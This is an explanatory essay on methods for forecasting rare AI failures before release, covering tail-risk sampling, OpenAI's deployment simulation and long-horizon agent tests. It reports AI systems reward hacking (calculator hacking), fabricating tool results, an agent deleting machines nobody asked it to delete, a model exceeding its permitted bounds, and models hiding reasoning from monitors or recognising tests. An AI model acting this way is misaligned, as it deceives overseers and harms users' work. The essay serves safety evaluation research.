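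*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies whole answers from five openly available chat models and shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The requests contained no jailbreaks, meaning wording designed to get round a model's safety training.

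To build the altered model, the researchers calculated the average difference between the target model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding that difference while the model writes makes it more willing to give harmful answers. They then made the altered model behave more like the target, either by blending the two models' probabilities or by letting the altered one write only the opening tokens. An automatic search over a tenth of the requests picked the settings that kept the weights most stable.

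Angell and colleagues report that this method matches plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found similar reductions for sycophancy and false statements on small sets of leading but harmless questions. The reductions were largest where the behaviour was rarest. But their benchmark was a plain sample of 10,000 answers, in which a 1-in-10,000 event appears about once. Some of the paper's estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and plain sampling cannot confirm those.

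In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger reduction in rollouts from a simpler procedure. They blend a model with a version of it that has lost its tendency to refuse, mixing the two models' raw scores for each next token. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend rises. For instance, if a blend with a 50% share complied 10% of the time and one with a 70% share complied 1% of the time, the predicted rate for the original model would be about 0.03%.

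The test used one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a standard set of 200 harmful requests. Pernice and Aranguri kept the requests with which the model never complied in 100 tries and tested whether each method could pick out those with which it complied at least once in 100,000. Their method sorted the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This measures ranking, and a method could rank requests correctly while getting every probability wrong by the same factor. The post also reports beating importance sampling, but its version used the refusal-free model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues did, which a fair comparison would include.

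It may be possible to estimate the probabilities of even rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model by adjusting its weights and, unlike Angell and colleagues, need no examples of the behaviour to start from. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. They tested it on whether particular tokens appeared in the text, because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events.

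Long answers are a problem for all methods that weight answers. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences between the two models compound. If the models differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and left longer exchanges for later work. An agent's trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens, so estimating rare failures in agents this way will probably require altered models better than any shown so far.

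### When the forecasts can go wrong

The Anthropic researchers chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation grows. They reason that looking for the worst of many prompts is similar, and they found that the resulting line usually fits. But the line is fitted to ten points, so a change in any one of them can shift the forecast. In the invented example, if the worst of the 1,000 test prompts had an elicitation probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 2% to less than 0.6%. The researchers suggest adding error margins and checking which of the three families fits best, but the published method does neither.

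A test set may also be too small to contain the prompts that matter. If one prompt in 50,000 has a form that bypasses safety training altogether, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts, and the line may fit them closely while the forecast is badly wrong, with nothing in the test results to reveal the mistake.

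Every forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as future ones. The researchers could not test this assumption, because they drew both sets from a single batch written by one model. Angell and colleagues showed that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. They had the model Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to get round the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the most effective rewording.

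They then used measurements on some prompts to forecast the worst case among unseen ones, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was an easy test. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so both sets contained versions of the same requests and the checking set was little more than twice the size of the fitting set.

The dependence on prompts is even clearer in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026). They estimate the probability of extreme answers without access to a model's weights. They generate prompts by a random process, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, search for more prompts like them, and repeat. They then multiply the shares kept at each stage, so keeping a tenth of the prompts at each of four stages gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries,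 they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings of tokens picked with the help of an unrelated model, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common such answers are after release.

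The forecast treats prompts as independent draws, but people share jailbreaks that work. In the invented example, if 10,000 people copied the worst prompt, with its 2% elicitation probability, they would get about 200 harmful answers. Attackers will also reword prompts that fail. The Anthropic team tested only attackers who do not adapt, and proposed that developers keep updating the forecast from production traffic, which would pick up some of these changes after release.

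Most importantly, someone has to name the behaviour in advance. Each method needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is a failure, and some also need examples of the failure or a model altered to produce it often. This works for harmful instructions, which developers have worried about for years, but it would not have worked for calculator hacking, which nobody had thought to look for. Finding that kind of flaw means searching ordinary use for anything strange. Deployment simulation does this by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model.

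## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

In deployment simulation, a developer takes real conversations with the model currently in use, deletes the model's last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Nobody has to invent prompts or decide beforehand what to look for. Because the conversations are a fair sample of recent use, the developer can also use the share of bad replies among the new ones to forecast how common they will be after release.

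OpenAI researchers published an early version of this method in December 2025, and the company announced a fuller version in June 2026. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from OpenAI.

### The five steps

1. Pick messages at random from those that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
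3. Run an automated audit over the new responses to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any finds to the list of known misbehaviours, fix the grader's instructions for each one, and count. If 12 of every 100,000 simulated responses contain harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The last step sets the method apart from most safety tests. Unlike a score of 94% on a set of difficult prompts, a forecast of 12 per 100,000 is a prediction that can later be found wrong. Fixing the graders in advance prevents the developer from adjusting the measurement after seeing the real numbers.

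### How OpenAI tested the method

Williams and colleagues used the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. They made forecasts for every model except GPT-5, which only supplied conversations for the first replay. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were final before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

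The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing tool results, hiding uncertainty and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used the results on difficult prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they exist for only nine of the prohibited-content categories. To turn a test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the three earlier models' scores and real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The second forecast was that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

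### Whether a problem will get better or worse

Nine comparable categories over three releases give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all categories, including those with no difficult-prompt test, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

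The gap of 92% to 54% slightly overstates the advantage of replaying conversations over testing with difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt. The test therefore predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, replaying scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. Still, a test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes between models. The rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the difficult prompts did not predict the increase.

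A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16, a smaller advantage. Both methods missed one large change. They predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

### How close the forecast rates were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

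The correlation is limited evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad ordering right will correlate well with the outcome. Based on the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The preregistered test was harder. If K of N real responses showed a behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score was

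−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct, so lower scores are better. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. The test gave no evidence that the simulation was better (p = 0.66).

Common misbehaviours dominate the score, and the simulation predicted one of them well and another badly. GPT-5.2 had misreported or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast a threefold rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. For fabricated facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

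Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to the many rates that hardly changed between the two models. Where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 categories. Where it changed less, the simulation had the smaller error in only 3 of 9, because its biases were larger than the change being measured. The simulation is therefore more useful for detecting large changes than for precise measurement.

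The team preregistered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They kept the same categories and statistical tests. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was an error in the difficult-prompt estimates. In the other, they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

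| Version of the forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First filing, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers publish all three versions and say that the last comparison with difficult prompts does not count as confirmation, although its p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The forecasts made before release, which a developer would have had to rely on, did not clearly beat either alternative.

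### Calculator hacking

The strongest evidence for the method is a flaw that OpenAI had missed, GPT-5.1's tendency to do arithmetic in its web browser while appearing to run a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns high ratings in training without doing what the ratings are supposed to reward.

The browser misuse first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's conversations contained no examples of it, but they did contain the ordinary requests that triggered it. When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer GPT-5's users, it misused the browser again, and the automated audit flagged this as a new kind of misbehaviour. With enough everyday requests, the replay could expose the fault without anyone having to imagine it first, as a test writer would.

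Calculator hacking was an easy target because it was common and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit. A better test of whether a search can find unexpected problems is to hide a known category from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a test of the monitor that OpenAI uses on its own coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or 4. After OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it still gave a rating of at least 2 to 95% of the cases it had previously rated 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them. So the monitor still detected a problem in nearly all of these cases, but it would not have passed more than half of them to a reviewer.

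The same behaviour also produced the method's worst failure. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to mostly disappear, but it roughly tripled.

To locate errors like this, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate, so any gap must come from the simulated environment. The remaining error comes from the difference between what GPT-5.2's users typed and what GPT-5.4's users typed. The two parts multiply:

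forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

Most of the 21-fold error came from the environment, as did most of the other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through software that differed from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have been unusually sensitive to the mismatch, because misuse of a tool probably depends heavily on how the tool responds.

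This is mostly good for the method, since a developer can fix its own software but can't control what people type. It also means that a simulated rate of zero should be interpreted with care. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main model that July, showed no calculator hacking. With the earlier software, that result would have been very weak evidence that the behaviour would be absent in real use. The newer software reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates of misaligned behaviour to within a median factor of 1.5, though some of the gaps were too large to be due to chance.

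### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even when the prompts are good. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people grade or oversee it. In its research on metagaming, OpenAI noted that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways. GPT-5.2 wrote all the responses, and separate copies of it classified each transcript as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched it for metagaming.

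| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

For each kind of ordinary test, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the 5% of real conversations it mistook for tests, people seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

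Simulated conversations score like real ones partly because only the last reply is simulated. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* says that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", but the experiment shows only that replayed conversations contain few of the usual signs of a test. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier replies. In a real forecast, the new model would be continuing an older model's replies, and it might notice that they don't sound like its own.

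In two of the three measures, models showed clearly less awareness of being tested in the simulation than in real use. A likely reason, given in a reply in the forum discussion of the summary by Williams and colleagues, is that models tend to suspect a test when a tool throws an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and a simulation without realistic tools may have fewer such surprises. If so, the lower awareness is a sign that the simulation is less realistic, and it may be missing moments in which models misbehave.

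### Simulating the tools that agents use

Developers can't simply replay an agent's conversation, because the agent's next step depends on the state of the world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read and change files, run programs and contact other services. Recreating those files, programs and services as they were is usually impractical, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

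OpenAI's answer is to have a second model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks to read a file or call a service, the second model writes what the tool would probably have returned. It has four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical request gets the identical answer, including any failures that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it then stood, in an isolated environment where it can run commands
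- a database of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using only tasks for which they had the complete code. They showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. Without the aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

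That result depends on the judge, and a more capable judge may detect more. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time. The rates of misaligned behaviour are better evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

In one useful forecast, OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work found that GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. In one real case, an employee told the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose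 three others without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might have been lost.

OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* takes a less reassuring view of the longest bar in the company's chart, which represents 0.00251 of the tasks. That is about 1 task in 400, so a busy office could encounter a case every day.

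### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to a developer's user conversations, so OpenAI tested the method on a public substitute called WildChat. Researchers collected its million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats.

The team replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

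Two of the researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), extend the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Prompts from WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as in real use, even though WildChat's users had been talking to much older models. This suggests that old prompts may help reveal a new model's peculiarities.

For six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through several steps, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, unless they calculated the two figures differently, but the gap was also significant on a separate statistical measure. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than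 two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. A grader can often tell from the answer alone that a model claimed to do something it didn't, but it is much harder to tell that the model concealed its uncertainty.

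The post also compares 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that carries over to dangerous situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect everyday faults.

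OpenAI did all of this work, and it could check the WildChat forecasts only for its own models, because it had private data on their real rates. An auditor who replayed WildChat through another company's model would get a forecast without knowing how far to trust it. The researchers ask other developers to publish the same comparison, which would be an easy way to make outside audits more credible.

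### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has reported simulated rates in its system cards since GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". One suspected cause was removing personal details from conversations, which may have led the grader to see fabricated facts where there were none.

In July, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the results. If the simulation exaggerates a behaviour by the same factor for both models, the factor cancels out. OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged the overall risk to be largely unchanged. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time and did not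 correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would be expected to show a significant change.

A more serious gap in the same card is that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's real rates, because it had changed its simulation so much since April. It promised to make this comparison possible in future cards. Forecasts get their value from being checked after release, and a method that changes with every model may never build up a track record.

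OpenAI says the simulations have already influenced decisions about safeguards and releases. Its announcement gives no example, so outsiders can't tell whether a simulated rate has ever delayed a model's release.

### Where replay falls short

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent only one message a week, far fewer than they really send, a failure just below that rate would occur about 6,000 times a week. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause failures and correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does. This would still miss a failure if no past conversation contained its trigger.

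The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Use changes with the seasons, the news and the tools available. The typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a single model's life than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. Choosing the most recent conversations should help with gradual drift. It won't help when a model can do something new, because nobody has yet asked for it. Replaying ordinary search queries would not have shown Microsoft how its Bing chatbot would behave in a two-hour conversation.

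Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, which may be becoming less informative. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol received. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because the monitor can see less.

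OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope. But Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, had doubts about the value of its own tests because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the simulation paper, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in readable reasoning, for which he thinks there is currently no good substitute.

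METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had anticipated this problem in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

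Finally, a replay covers only one response at a time. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This is plausible for faults that a grader can recognise in a single response, as in all 20 of their categories, but much less convincing for faults that build up over several turns. The Bing chatbot gradually took on its users' tone, but in a replay an older model has written all the earlier replies, so a new model would join at the fifteenth question without having drifted. The coding simulations have the same weakness, since the candidate model takes over near the end of a task and the monitor judges only that last stretch.

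## Testing agents on tasks that last hours or days

Many of an agent's failures result from its own earlier steps, so testers have to run the agent from start to finish rather than replay only the end of a task. Such tests are slow and expensive, and few exist.

### How small errors add up

If a task has N necessary steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what came before, it gets them all right with probability

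pᴺ

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 95% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. A tester who tried nothing longer than 50 steps would think it close to perfect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent could make only about one error in 9,500 steps on average.

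The formula is a baseline, because agents can repair mistakes. An agent that errs in 1% of its steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 steps if every error is fatal. If it notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, the chance rises to 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a model in which survival over a long run likewise depends mainly on how often the agent detects its errors and recovers. But across 2,518 trajectories in the TRAVERSE collection, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

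The risk may also change as a run goes on. Let hₜ be the chance that a run which has not yet failed will fail at step t. The chance of completing N steps is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N)

Suppose an agent's risk of failure is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps and 0.5% per step after that. A 100-step test would show a success rate of about 90%. Assuming the risk per step stays constant, this predicts a success rate of about 37% over 1,000 steps, but the true rate would be about 1%.

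Some measurements suggest that agents become more likely to make errors as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in long runs, agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. But the errors were not assigned at random, so differences in difficulty could explain these results. Runs with early errors may have involved harder tasks, and the last steps of a task may be harder than the first.

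*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs, grouped by task length. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones. For most models, the first drop was already larger than steady compounding of errors would produce. The study's explanation is that agents tend to stick with a wrong tool call or hypothesis. That may be part of the cause, but the average was slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones, which suggests that the groups also differed in difficulty. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate of the ten on short tasks and then fell steeply, so a developer who chose among these models by their short-task scores would have chosen badly for long work.

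Agents also fail for different reasons on longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), researchers built tasks of increasing length in several domains and analysed more than 3,100 trajectories. On longer tasks, early mistakes in dividing up the work carried through into later actions, and agents lost track of more information and constraints as their context filled up. The researchers doubt that better models alone will fix these failures.

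Compounding isn't inevitable, though. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* claims that every model must eventually fall below any reliability target, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The system made several fresh model calls for each move and chose the move by vote. Voting greatly reduces the error rate when errors are independent. If one call errs 1% of the time, a majority of three errs about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 1 in 23,000 to 74%. The puzzle suits this approach unusually well because the position of the discs contains everything needed to choose the next move, whereas an agent rewriting a company's software has no such summary of the state of its work.

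### Instructions that fade

An agent can also complete its task while breaking a rule that it followed at the start.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with ordinary material rather than attacks. The researchers gave models standing rules about things always to do and things never to do, and checked whether the models followed both as the conversation grew. At turn 13 of a routine debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every reply, but broke a ban on bullet points in 63% of them. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B also followed the ban less as the conversation grew, while Gemma 4 31B followed it throughout. In another arm, the researchers replaced the tool descriptions that filled up the conversation with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of length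 from that of content.

The study covered only four models, and breaking a ban on bullet points is harmless. But many safety rules are also prohibitions, such as not deleting files or not contacting outsiders. If agents stop following those rules in the same way, a monitor that checks whether the agent still adds its required labels would not detect the problem. According to the study, two well-known tests of agent security cover only one to three turns, which is too few for a rule to fade.

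*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a test called SCARBench to study whether agents follow safety rules. The test puts harmless material of varying length between an early safety constraint and the point where that constraint matters, then checks whether the agent finishes the task safely. Most earlier work scored doing the task and obeying the constraint together. Scoring them separately matters because a run in which the agent does the task but ignores the constraint looks successful to anyone who checks only the result.

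The software that runs an agent can remove a rule from the text the model sees. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run outgrows the window, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary leaves out a constraint, the agent continues without it, and neither the agent nor the user is told. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists this unnoticed loss among the reasons that bigger context windows have not solved the problem.

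*T1* (2026), on training agents to work in a computer terminal, gives an example of how such a fault can go unnoticed. Because of a mismatch between two settings, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary of an agent's history failed, and the software kept only a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. Training still produced trajectories and rewards, and the extra turns could have meant that agents were being more thorough, so the researchers recommend inspecting what remains in an agent's context after each compaction.

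### What a handful of long tests can show

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR. It times human experts on each task in a set, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A 16-hour task is one that takes a human expert 16 hours. An agent may finish it much sooner, so even these tasks may not show how it behaves after running for days.

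In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only 5 take 16 hours or longer, and on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set.

If an agent behaved properly on all five of the longest tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate in tasks of that length would be 45%. This figure comes from the exact calculation behind the rule of three, because the rule itself is inaccurate for so few tasks. With 31 tasks and no failures, the bound would be about 9%. Neither result could support a claim that an agent is safe to leave alone for days, and METR's tasks measure whether agents succeed, not whether they stay within their instructions along the way.

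The scarcity also makes capability estimates unstable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". As models solve nearly everything in the set, the results also depend more on how METR analyses them, and METR found that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, which complicates extrapolation from short tasks to long ones.

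METR released a new version of its tests in November 2026. In the title of their post about it, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work that no program can mark automatically. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The additions extend the range of the tests, but someone has to judge each open-ended result by hand, so such tests will probably remain few.

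Success on real work is also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to company figures reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

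METR's original paper listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length. For example, few of the tasks have penalties for mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents. Tests of single agents cannot show how agents act together, as they did in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### OpenAI's long-running model

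In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by some employees, the model acted outside its permitted bounds in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, and on 20 July it published an account of what it had changed.

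The new model's persistence was a large part of the problem. Earlier models tended to stop and report back when they met an obstacle, while this one often kept trying, sometimes for an hour or more. That is useful in a mathematician's assistant, but it also led the model into situations that the older tests did not cover because they were built for models that gave up sooner.

OpenAI made new tests from the incidents because it reasoned that a test should match real use in both the kind of work and its length, and incidents from real use already do. OpenAI says that models that improved on these tests later behaved more safely in real use, but it gives no figures. This would be the most valuable result in the post, because few developers have shown that a better score on a long test predicts better behaviour.

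The company had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which agrees with the outside studies of fading rules, so it also trained the model specifically to remember them. The retrained model stayed within its instructions for longer.

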